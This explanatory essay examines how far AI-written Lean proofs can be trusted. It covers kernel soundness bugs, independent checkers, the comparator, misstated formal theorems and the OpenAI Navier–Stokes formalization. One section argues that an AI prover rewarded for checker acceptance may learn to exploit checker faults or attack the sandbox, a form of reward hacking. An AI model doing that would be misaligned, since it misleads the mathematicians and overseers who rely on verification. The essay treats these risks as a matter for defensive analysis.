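Lean treats every statement as a type, which is a category that an expression can belong to. A proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement.

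```
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

This line assumes a proof `h` that P implies Q and a proof `p` of P, and gives `h p`, the result of applying `h` to `p`, as a proof of Q. The kernel checks that `h` needs a proof of P, that `p` is one, and that `h p` therefore has type Q. If `p` were a proof of some other statement, the kernel would reject the line. A long formal proof consists largely of steps like this, nested inside one another.

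Some of the kernel's other work is harder to program correctly. It often has to compute whether two expressions that look different, such as 2 + 2 and 4, are equal. It also has to check every new data type that an author declares. Lean defines the natural numbers, for example, as a type that contains zero and the successor of each of its members. The kernel uses that declaration to generate the rule for proof by induction. It has to reject badly formed declarations, because they could produce rules that allow proofs of false statements.

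Authors rarely write proofs in the kernel's own language. They use tactics, small programs such as the `rw` in the earlier proof about even numbers, which build the expression for them. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, explains that a bug in a tactic does not threaten Lean's soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

### What a user still has to trust

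Trusting a Lean proof requires trusting that Lean's logic is free of contradictions. One of its three standard axioms makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped together, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, supplies an element of any type known to have one. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so better software cannot remove the need for this trust. The worry is small, though, because ordinary mathematics relies on similar principles, and mathematicians have used them for about a century without finding a contradiction.

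The kernel and the software underneath it are a more likely source of trouble. A compiler turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions, and the running program depends on other code to manage memory and handle large numbers. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the notes for an August release, describes faults in the memory and arithmetic code that a logician wouldn't find by studying the kernel's rules. Lean counts how many places refer to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, that count could overflow, and somebody could exploit the resulting corruption to prove a falsehood. Older versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers, could also give wrong answers in rare cases.

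Hardware can fail too. A flipped bit in memory could make the checker accept an invalid proof, but is much more likely to crash the program or make it reject a valid one. Running the check again on another machine removes most of this risk.

Authors can also choose to trust more than they need to. Lean's native evaluation feature runs a calculation as fast compiled code and accepts the answer without having the kernel repeat it. The security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a case where the compiled code for cutting a piece out of a string of text disagreed with its logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a tiny bogus proof of the theorem with Lean's usual blue check marks beside it. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after it.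 The kernel was not at fault, and a user could have spotted the problem by asking Lean to list the proof's axioms, because native evaluation appears there as an extra one. The Claude agents' Fermat proof uses only the three standard axioms.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

A Lean file can run programs while Lean compiles it, so a hostile file could change how Lean interprets the theorem's statement or tamper with the user's computer. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

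The manual's most thorough method uses a program called the comparator, which is described in Lean's *Comparator*. The user first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. The comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files the proof's code can change.
2. It exports the result to a plain format that other programs can read.
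3. It confirms that the statement, and every definition the statement uses, match the trusted file.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again, and optionally through nanoda, a separate checker written in the language Rust.

Users must not compile the submitted files themselves before running the comparator, since this could let hostile code alter the trusted statement. Lean's developers built the comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions, where entrants had a reason to cheat. Users still have to trust the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware and at least one kernel.

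### Why a second checker helps, and by how much

A small kernel reduces the risk because experts have less code to examine. An independent checker reduces it further, because a false proof then has to get past two programs. The Lean project hosts a public collection of kernels that anyone can add to, so that disagreements between kernels can expose bugs that one alone would miss.

The proof checker lean4lean is written in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that the checker can handle all of Mathlib and runs between 20 and 50 percent slower than the official kernel. Because it is a Lean program, people can prove theorems about it in Lean, and Carneiro had proved parts of it correct. A complete proof would rule out many programming errors, although somebody would have to check that proof too.

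The benefit of a second checker depends on whether it wrongly accepts the same proofs as the first. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, both will accept about one bad proof in a million. But if a tenth of the first checker's wrong acceptances come from a mistake that the second shares, both will accept at least one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

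Different checkers do sometimes share mistakes. Carneiro's checker handles data types with code adapted from the official kernel, so it inherited one of the July faults. An August fault affected both the official kernel and nanoda, even though a different programmer wrote nanoda in a different language. People who implement the same logic may misunderstand the same difficult point or copy the same solution. External checkers may also rely on the same program to export the proof, in which case a mistake in the export would affect all of them.

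### Reading a sample of the proof

Reading lines at random would add little independent assurance. Suppose one line in the 13-million-line Fermat proof is wrong. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen lines has a chance of 1,000/13,000,000, or about 0.008 percent, of seeing it. She would have to read 6.5 million lines to have an even chance, and she would also have to recognise the mistake.

Sampling is good at detecting common errors. If one line in a hundred were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 lines would almost certainly include a bad one. But a single bad step can invalidate a proof, and a random sample will usually miss it.

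Remarkably, a tiny sample can be enough if somebody first rewrites the proof in a special form. This follows from the PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra, Madhu Sudan and other computer scientists proved in the early 1990s. The letters stand for "probabilistically checkable proof". Applied to formal proofs, the theorem provides an encoding and a randomised test for any statement and any maximum length n:

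- If the statement has a formal proof of length at most n, there is an encoded version that always passes the test.
- If it has no such proof, any file that anyone supplies will fail the test with probability at least 1/2.

The test reads only a fixed number of bits, however large n is. The encoded proof is longer than the original, but its length grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The encoding spreads any error across the whole file. Suppose a file contains d + 1 numbers. Using arithmetic modulo a large prime, one can find a polynomial of degree at most d that passes through them and store its values at 100d points instead. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so changing one of the original numbers and encoding the list again changes at least 99 percent of the stored values.

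A PCP encoding uses polynomials in a similar way to express the claim that every step of the proof obeys the rules. If one step breaks a rule, an equation between polynomials fails at most points, so a check at a random point will probably reveal the error. A cheat could fill the file with other numbers, so other checks confirm that it contains the values of such polynomials, or something very close to them. Further layers of encoding then reduce the reading to a fixed number of bits.

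If a bad file passes one test with probability at most 1/2, it passes 40 independent tests with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. Later researchers showed that a test can read as few as three bits if one accepts an error slightly above 1/2. With an error of 0.51 per test, 40 tests would read 120 bits, enough to store about 15 letters. The chance of accepting a file when no valid proof exists would be at most 0.51⁴⁰, or about two in a trillion.

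This does little for the proofs considered here. A machine has to process the whole proof to encode it, and encodings that allow such short tests are far too large to be practical. The tester must also wait until the file is fixed before choosing where to look, or a cheat could prepare the right bits in advance. More importantly, the encoding has to include the rules of the kernel. If one of those rules is faulty, a false proof that obeys it will still pass the test.

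The PCP theorem therefore saves computing time, but we still have to trust a kernel. Computing time is not the main problem, since a machine can compile the Fermat proof and check every line in under six hours. Cryptographers use more practical methods related to the theorem to let a weak computer confirm a long calculation done by a powerful one. These methods might someday let a person confirm on a phone that a kernel had accepted a giant proof.

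### The soundness bugs of July and August 2026

Patrick Hulin discovered the first of the July bugs with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and a patched version of Lean came out on July 22. The kernel already rejected definitions and theorems that contained free variables, which are symbols whose meaning is left unspecified, but it did not check for them in a related type of declaration called an opaque declaration. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this bug, and such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect the comparator.

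The next bug was more serious because it did affect the comparator. It came to light through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem open for nearly a century. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced in Lean with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

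skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project. De Moura explained that the official kernel had failed to check part of certain data types that are nested inside others. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated fault meant that it failed to verify a name elsewhere in the proof. Kumar's file exploited both faults by using an expression that the official kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. A separate report had already revealed nanoda's fault, and a fix was available about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug.

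Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released a patched version the same day. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the release. The response was impressively fast, but the false disproof had already been public for three days.

De Moura argues that the fault was in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory, and that an author could reach it only by sending a declaration directly to the kernel, because the part of Lean that processes ordinary files would have caught the error. He thinks independent checking still works, since a false proof needed two separate bugs to get through, but that users have to keep both checkers up to date. This is reasonable, although one AI-assisted file got past both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule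 out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the bugs surfaced together because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

The Collatz episode prompted a wider search. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the August 10 release, lists 12 changes related to the kernel's soundness and robustness. Five fixed definite soundness problems, including the two from July. Another release followed on August 21, after Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find a fault in how the kernel stored earlier results of its equality test. If the kernel had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it would conclude that A equals C without checking. Because the test sometimes fails to identify equal expressions, this shortcut could make the result depend on the order of the checks. An OpenAI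 agent then wrote two different exploits based on this fault.

The table lists six of the faults that Lean's developers fixed in those two months.

| Release | Fault | What would still have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | No check for free variables in one type of declaration | The comparator |
| July 28 | Part of some nested data types went unchecked | An up-to-date version of nanoda |
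| August 10 | The kernel missed some ways of writing the type of all propositions | An external checker such as nanoda |
| August 21 | Answers about equality depended on the order of earlier questions | nanoda |
| August 21 | A test for whether an expression is a proposition could give the wrong answer | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| August 21 | A memory count could overflow | nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime software |

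No single checker in the last column would have caught every fault. People and AI systems were looking much harder than before, so the list doesn't mean that Lean had become less reliable, and each fix made the kernel better. But finding this many faults in a month makes it hard to believe none are left.

### How much should go into the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the false Collatz disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He says he is not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and for all he knows "a new and monstrous bug" will turn up tomorrow. But the question in his title is a good one, because proof assistants differ a great deal in how much they do in the kernel.

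Lean's kernel handles nested data types itself, and the Collatz fault was in that code. Isabelle and HOL Light (which Hales used for most of the Kepler proof) handle them in ordinary code outside the kernel. When a user declares a new data type, that code builds it from simpler objects and proves its induction rule as a theorem. The kernel checks each step, so a mistake in the outside code normally makes the construction fail instead of producing a false rule.

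This approach goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant developed from 1975. As in HOL Light, only the kernel's rules can create a theorem. *50 years of proof assistants* notes that this makes it unnecessary to keep whole proofs, which saved memory. But it also means that these systems don't, by default, produce a complete proof for a second checker. Lean does, so programs like nanoda can check its proofs again.

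A smaller kernel would probably have prevented the Collatz fault, but Lean's larger one comes with proofs that other programs can easily recheck. Moving data types out of Lean's kernel would be difficult because they are a basic part of its logic. Ideally, a system for AI-written proofs would have both a very small kernel and proofs that anyone can export.

### Why a prover that gains from cheating is harder to check

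For honest mathematicians, a kernel with a few obscure faults is nearly as good as a perfect one, because they don't know where the faults are and aren't looking for them. Triggering the Collatz fault required sending the kernel an unusual data type by an unusual route, which would almost never happen by accident in a mistaken argument about prime numbers.

An AI system may have learned to look for faults in a proof checker even if nobody intended it to and the system has no wish to deceive anyone. If a company rewards the system whenever a checker accepts its proof, training will reinforce whatever led to the reward, whether that was a good argument or an exploit.

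AI systems can also make far more attempts than people. Suppose that one attempt in a million finds an exploitable fault. A mathematician who submits 1,000 proofs in a lifetime has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. Now suppose that 10,000 agents each make 1,000 independent attempts. That is about as many agents as ran at once in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷), or more than 99.99 percent. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and real attempts would not be independent, but the example shows how a fault that people are unlikely to find by chance can become a practical problem.

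Cheating also weakens the case for using several checkers. The earlier calculation, in which two independent checkers let through one bad proof in a million, assumes that bad proofs arrive more or less at random. A cheating prover can search for a bad proof that both checkers accept, so their average failure rate matters less than whether the prover can find one. A prover could also bypass the kernels and attack the sandbox or the copy of the checker that a user downloads.

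Checkers keep improving after a proof is published, but the proof cannot change, so the people checking it have a lasting advantage. A proof that exploits a fault in a checker will fail once developers fix that fault. Mathematicians should therefore recheck important proofs with later versions of the same checker, and with checkers that did not exist when the AI system wrote the proof.

Very long proofs are hard to keep checkable as proof software changes. Claude reported that moving the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and that 5,672 of those needed individual repair. Archiving a copy in the kernel's language might avoid much of this work, if future checkers could still read the format.

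### How people checked the Fermat proof

The platform behind the Fermat proof checked each theorem separately, so it could miss circular reasoning. If one agent proves A by assuming B, and another proves B by assuming A, both proofs pass the check, but neither statement has been proved. A Claude agent explained this limit to the team within half an hour of the last theorem being marked as proved, and said that the team should not yet call Fermat's Last Theorem formalized. Building everything as a single Lean project ruled out this problem, because Lean does not accept circular proofs.

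Anthropic then ran the comparator, which confirmed that the proof established exactly the statement in a separate reference file and used no extra axioms. Anthropic also ran a version of nanoda that it had modified to run faster. It says the changes did not alter the checking rules, and it published the changes so that others could confirm this. The nanoda run is particularly useful because nanoda did not have the overflow fault, and Anthropic's build used a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory, far more than the fault required.

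Kevin Buzzard also checked the result himself. According to The Next Web, he compiled the code, ran the standard checking tool and then looked for signs of cheating. He asked an AI agent to flag every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof. It returned roughly 100 lines. He read them and found that they defined a convenience tactic.

Lean's ordinary processing of definitions and proofs would have caught an attempt to use the Collatz fault, so a cheat would have needed some other kind of code to reach the kernel directly. Buzzard looked in the small part of the repository where such code would have to be, which was a much better use of his time than reading 1,000 lines at random.

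Buzzard's inspection still depended on the agent's list being complete. According to Claude's own assessment of the proof, 31 percent of the proof's bytes are generated preambles, which switch off certain Lean features to keep each proof's environment stable. The agent evidently didn't count these among the 100 lines. They are probably harmless, but a simple program with published rules would have given a more trustworthy list than an AI agent. Buzzard's method would also miss any fault that an ordinary definition or proof could trigger.

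Buzzard also reported that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness issues in the version used for the proof. How reassuring this is depends on which version that was. The agents appear to have started with Lean 4.30, and in August Lean's developers urged everyone using 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade because of faults in the kernel and the software that runs it. The review is also limited evidence because other searches at about the same time were finding bugs.

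The content of the proof is better evidence. Buzzard says the code plainly develops the mathematics the theorem needs, and he considers it extremely unlikely that a hack completed the proof. An agent that had found a way to prove anything would have had little reason to formalize thousands of pages of number theory. It could still have used an exploit on one difficult lemma, but that exploit would also have had to get past nanoda.

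Even if this had happened, mathematicians would still have Wiles's proof, so it would not have led them to believe anything false. The Riemann proof has no earlier human proof to support it, so a hidden exploit in it could leave mathematicians believing a false statement and building on it for years. They therefore have a stronger reason to run new checkers on that proof whenever somebody finds another soundness bug.

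## Whether the formal statement says what people think it says

Even a faultless proof checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Somebody has to write the formal statement, and one mistake in it can turn a deep theorem into a trivial one.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

This Lean code looks like a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
theorem fermat_typo (a b c n : Nat) (hn : 2 < n)
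    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : c < 0) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd hc (Nat.not_lt_zero c)
```

The conclusion and the first three conditions are correct, but the author has typed `c < 0` instead of `0 < c`. No natural number is less than zero, so the condition `hc` leads to a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. The last line is therefore a complete proof. The theorem is true only because it applies to no numbers. Logicians call such a statement vacuous. The code contains no `sorry` and no extra axioms, so every sound checker will accept it.

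An unsuitable definition can cause the same trouble less visibly. Lean requires a function to return a value for every input, so Mathlib's functions return a default, or "junk value", where a mathematician would call the result undefined. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which n is the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number equals itself plus 0. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean takes n to be 0 and accepts a theorem about 1/(n + 1). A reader of that theorem would naturally assume that n exists.

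No kernel can detect these mistakes, because what the author meant is not in the file. Bastounis and colleagues imagine an AI system that has to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but mistakenly writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are provable, and nothing in the code shows which one the author wanted. A second checker doesn't help, since it reads the same file.

A kernel that rejected impossible conditions would reject much of ordinary mathematics. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, uses lemmas about an elliptic curve that assume a counterexample exists, in order to show that none does. No program can recognise all impossible conditions anyway.

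Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on translation. They replace the sum of two numbers in their example with other polynomial expressions and ask whether the least n exists. Answering this for every polynomial is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed that no program can do that in general. So no AI system can always tell whether a passage has a faithful translation. This limit applies only to a system that must answer in every case, and people face it too. A cautious translator could decline whenever it had no proof that the number exists. We can infer little from this result about how often AI systems mistranslate real papers.

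### What a person still has to read

Even when a proof is too long to read, someone has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, stopping only at definitions that other people have already examined. They can skip the lemmas and any definitions that appear only inside the proof, because these don't affect what the final theorem means.

For Fermat's Last Theorem this takes a minute, because the code above, with the typo corrected, states the theorem without any new definitions.

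The Navier–Stokes problem takes much longer. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a public Lean file separate from OpenAI's, uses 11 definitions to state the four official alternatives. Seven of those definitions matter for statement C, which is about breakdown in unbounded space. One defines divergence, the net outflow of fluid at a point, and the others set conditions on the starting velocity, the outside force and the solution. These definitions depend on Mathlib's definitions of derivatives, integrals and smooth functions.

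Junk values also affect how Lean checks that a fluid is incompressible. Such a fluid must have zero divergence everywhere, but Lean sets a derivative to zero where none exists, so a velocity field automatically meets this requirement at any point where it isn't differentiable. This is harmless in Google DeepMind's file because a separate condition requires the velocity to be smooth. Without that condition, the divergence requirement would rule out much less than it appears to.

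The start of the flow also needs care, because the equations involve a rate of change over time and at time zero there is no earlier flow to compare with. Google DeepMind uses a one-sided derivative then, while another project, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, imposes the equations only after time zero. Both choices seem reasonable, but a reader has to notice the difference and decide whether it matters.

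Whether a mistake in the formal statement makes a theorem easier to prove depends on where the mistake is. Statement C is that for some permitted starting flow and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists. This would be easy to prove if the definition of a solution were so strict that nothing satisfied it, or if the conditions allowed a rough force, which a smooth flow cannot balance. Statement A, that flows without an outside force stay smooth, could become too easy to prove if the definition of a solution were too loose. So anyone auditing OpenAI's theorem should look hardest for unnecessary requirements on solutions and missing requirements on forces.

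### Famous problems stated wrongly

These dangers are real. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* contains formal versions of all seven Clay problems and a dated list of corrections. One correction concerns P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Until September 2026, a mistake in how the code represented solutions made every problem count as quickly checkable, including problems no computer can solve. The formal statement that P and NP differ was therefore easy, in principle, to prove.

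The repository's version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem about geometric shapes defined by polynomial equations, was worse. Kevin Buzzard contributed a Lean proof that it was vacuously true, because under the repository's definitions none of those shapes had any points. A second, independent fault would have made the statement false once somebody repaired the first. The maintainers now warn that the statement is not a valid target.

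An earlier version of the Navier–Stokes file had a single target, "A or B or C or D". A proof of any one of the four counts as a solution, but the combined statement can be proved without showing which of them is true. Either all flows with no outside force stay smooth, which is A, or some flow breaks down with a force of zero, which is a case of C. Apart from a simple rescaling, "A or C" is therefore true by logic alone. The repository now includes a complete Lean proof of the combined statement, which uses no fluid dynamics and wouldn't win the prize. The maintainers removed the combined target in June, but it was back in July, and they removed it again in September.

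The Hodge statement was unusually hard to write because Mathlib lacks much of the mathematics it needs. The mistakes in the P versus NP and Navier–Stokes statements are more worrying because people understand those problems well enough to state them. An AI system searching for any proof Lean would accept could have found these mistakes before a person did.

### Whether OpenAI proved the prize problem

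OpenAI's Lean proof raises two separate questions: whether its final theorem states the prize problem, and whether the proof uses the same argument as the one in OpenAI's paper.

OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes two theorems that match C and D and hold for every positive viscosity. But the descriptions are prose summaries, and the formal definitions could still contain a mistake.

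OpenAI also provides instructions for checking the proof with the comparator. An outsider who uses OpenAI's reference files still has to read them. By September 20, Gamburd could find no announcement that anyone outside the company had built the code in a clean environment, audited its imports and axioms, and confirmed that the statements were C and D. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), written the same month, lists comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim as part of an independent review that was still incomplete.

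None of this is evidence of a mismatch. Bastounis and colleagues, who are among the strictest critics of the formalization, accept that the code shows the theorem is correct. But their paper examines intermediate steps, so it doesn't replace an audit of the final statement. That audit should take much less work than refereeing the 166-page paper.

### Whether the Lean proof is the proof in the paper

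Bastounis and colleagues argue that the formal proof and the prose proof differ, so the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the prose is right. In a small example, they gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and they asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct Lean proof, so the successful check was no evidence for the original argument. An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts its code is likely to repair or replace a faulty step.

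They then identify two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function that repeats periodically in two directions, φ is the unknown, and N is the derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ in terms of m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version uses m + 5.

Both arguments break F into waves, each with a frequency k. If F has s bounded derivatives, the size of its waves shrinks at least as fast as |k|⁻ˢ. Solving for φ can multiply a wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ. The contribution of each wave is then at most about

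|k|^(m + 1 − s).

With s = m + 4 this is |k|⁻³, and with s = m + 5 it is |k|⁻⁴. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so either choice works. The paper's bound is stronger than the one in Lean, but this standard calculation is enough to prove the stronger bound, so the mismatch gives no reason to doubt the lemma.

The second, more substantial difference is in the proof that two solutions with the same starting flow and force must have the same velocity. OpenAI's prose paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs one solution whose velocity becomes infinite, but statement C requires that no smooth solution exists. Proving C therefore also requires ruling out any other solution that stays smooth, which is why this result matters.

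At inequality (10.19), the paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper cites a theorem about a type of integral transform, but the Lean proof uses an easier case of that theorem together with a different inequality. The AI system may have changed the argument because a formal proof cannot cite a theorem that nobody has formalized.

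Bastounis and colleagues had help from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had used to write the formalization. Each time they told it that they suspected a mistranslation, it described the difference in just over three minutes. Checking by hand took them much longer. They expect further differences in the Navier–Stokes code and in OpenAI's companion proof about fluids without viscosity, but have not examined that proof in detail.

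They say they are not claiming that the prose proof is wrong. Their two examples show that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't check every step of its paper, and referees should take that seriously. But they go too far when they say that we can learn nothing about the prose from a correct formal proof. If the two proofs follow the same route at most steps, the formal one is good evidence for those steps. Knowing that the theorem is true is also encouraging, because an error in the paper is then more likely to be repairable.

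Authors can make the comparison easier by disclosing the differences. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), a paper on a related set of equations, says that its Lean proof departs from the written argument at some steps. It also says that AI has audited the written proofs but no external human has reviewed them. OpenAI could go further and publish a list that pairs each lemma in its paper with the corresponding Lean theorem and marks every difference.

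### An expert review of a proof without gaps

Bad definitions can also be a problem when the final statement is right. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) studies a formalization of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. Cohomology groups measure, roughly, how far local information on a space fails to fit together globally. Under the theorem, these groups are zero in degrees above the dimension of the space, provided the space satisfies a finiteness condition.

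Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so the AI agent could not invent a definition that made the theorem trivial. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a textbook proof to follow, and used another AI prover for some of the smaller lemmas. After nine active days they had about 5,000 lines of Lean with no `sorry`. One of the two, an expert on Mathlib, spent a week reviewing the code as a possible addition to a library. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, then spent about two weeks working through a checklist based on the review, and the expert reviewed the result.

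| Part of the code | First review | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| File organisation | Confusing | Fixed |
| Definitions | Dozens, many of them too specific or unnecessary | No noticeable improvement |
| Intermediate theorems | Mostly too narrow to reuse | Requested changes made, but the agents found few others themselves |
| Basic facts about cohomology | No organised set, so proofs kept returning to the definition | Collected in one file, but cluttered |
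| Proofs | Long and hard to follow | Better, but uneven |

The agent had written 62 definitions, and the reviewer thought only one was done properly. One of the worst duplicated an existing Mathlib definition under a long name that mentioned cohomology and filtered colimits, although the definition had nothing to do with either. Someone who saw that name in a theorem statement would be badly misled.

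The agents did well when a request had a clear end point, such as removing an unnecessary assumption from a theorem, but badly when they had to anticipate what later users would need. This supports Joseph Myers's worry that AI systems would tidy their proofs without detecting that the definitions were the problem.

None of these faults made the main theorem false or changed its meaning, since its statement used none of the agent's definitions. The faults become dangerous when someone states a new theorem using those definitions, because readers then have to understand them to know what the theorem means. The study covers one theorem and one reviewer, who was also an author and knew which version he was reading. Newer models may design definitions better, but Ilin and Nugent give a good reason to review definitions separately from proofs.

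### Safeguards and what they miss

The simplest safeguard is to settle the statement before anyone has a proof. Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (December 2025) proposed a collection of trusted files that state open problems, so that a program such as the comparator could test any claimed proof against them. In the discussion that followed, Elliot Glazer said that people had probably already scrutinized Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis thoroughly. That was almost a year before Alpöge released his proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit it.

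A trusted file can still be wrong, as Rute acknowledged. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026), a study of how to detect translation errors, found faults in some of the "gold" statements that researchers use as references, including one that was vacuous. A translation that repeats a reference's mistake will pass when compared with that reference. The study also describes an automatic similarity measure that rejected a correct translation because it was worded differently.

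People can also test a statement by proving simple facts about it. Trying to find one set of numbers that satisfies the conditions is enough to expose the faulty version of Fermat, because none exists. In the correct version, a = b = c = 1 and n = 3 satisfy them. For Navier–Stokes, a useful test is to prove that a fluid at rest with no force on it counts as a solution. A definition that fails this test is far too strict, but one that passes could still exclude other flows that it should allow. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* keeps a library of tests like these, including proofs that expose old mistakes and should stop working once somebody corrects those mistakes.

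Proving later theorems also tests a definition, but it mostly catches definitions that make those theorems false. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that left out a restriction on variables at the end of a long definition of logical rules. Without such restrictions, one could infer "every number is even" from "x is even". The agent then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can trace such a failure to the missing restriction. When a mistake makes later theorems easier to prove, there is no failed proof to prompt anyone to look for it.

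Several people can also formalize the same problem separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The Millennium repository, for example, contains a proof that its statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to Mathlib's. Such a proof rules out a mistake that only one author made, but not a mistake that they share. The Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem originally omitted the requirement that pressure be periodic in the periodic versions, and had to be corrected. Two careful people working from the uncorrected text could have produced equivalent statements that both lacked this requirement.

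Using AI systems to compare statements with their sources takes less human work, but at least one large project shows that it can fail badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations. It relied mainly on other AI systems to test whether the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy looked at one book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56 percent of the target statements. He reported, in a comment quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, that he could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

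These safeguards work best for a famous problem, because many people have a reason to examine its statement. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow pointed out that an average referee would find it much harder to confirm that a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a new paper. Most of the papers OpenAI published in October are of that kind, and the mismatches Buzzard found among them show how basic the problem can be. A referee for one of those papers has no trusted statement to compare with and must first work out which theorem the code proves.

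## Whether a giant proof can be made understandable

A proof can be correct and prove exactly the intended statement while nobody understands why the statement is true. Mathematicians have often dealt with this by rewriting a long proof until people could follow it. That may not always work, because logicians have shown that some true statements have no short proofs. The AI-written proofs of 2026 may be long because no short proof exists, or only because nobody has simplified them.

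### Statements that have only long proofs

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced the basic result, that a stronger formal system proves more theorems than a weaker one and also allows much shorter proofs of some theorems that both can prove. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some of these theorems have a proof of length k in the stronger system but no proof shorter than f(k) in the weaker one. If f(k) is 2ᵏ, for example, a theorem with a 100-line proof in the stronger system could need more than 10³⁰ lines in the weaker one.

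Logicians call this effect speed-up. The standard example is a sentence about its own proofs. Let S be a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and let n be a large number. Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence G in the language of S with this meaning:

G: "G has no proof in S with fewer than n symbols."

We can then argue as follows:

1. Suppose G had a proof in S with fewer than n symbols. G would then be false, and one could prove this in S by checking the short proof. S would contain proofs of both G and its opposite, which is impossible in a consistent system. So G has no such proof, which means that G is true.
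2. G still has a proof in S. There are only finitely many strings of fewer than n symbols, and a proof can go through them one at a time, confirming that none of them proves G.
3. By step 1, every proof of G in S has at least n symbols.

If n is 10¹⁰⁰, G itself is short, but any proof of it in S needs more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

People can understand why G is true, because step 1 explains it in a few sentences. That step assumes that S is consistent, which S cannot prove. If we add this assumption as an axiom, step 1 becomes a short formal proof. So the textbook example of a truth with only long proofs in one system has an easy proof in a slightly stronger one.

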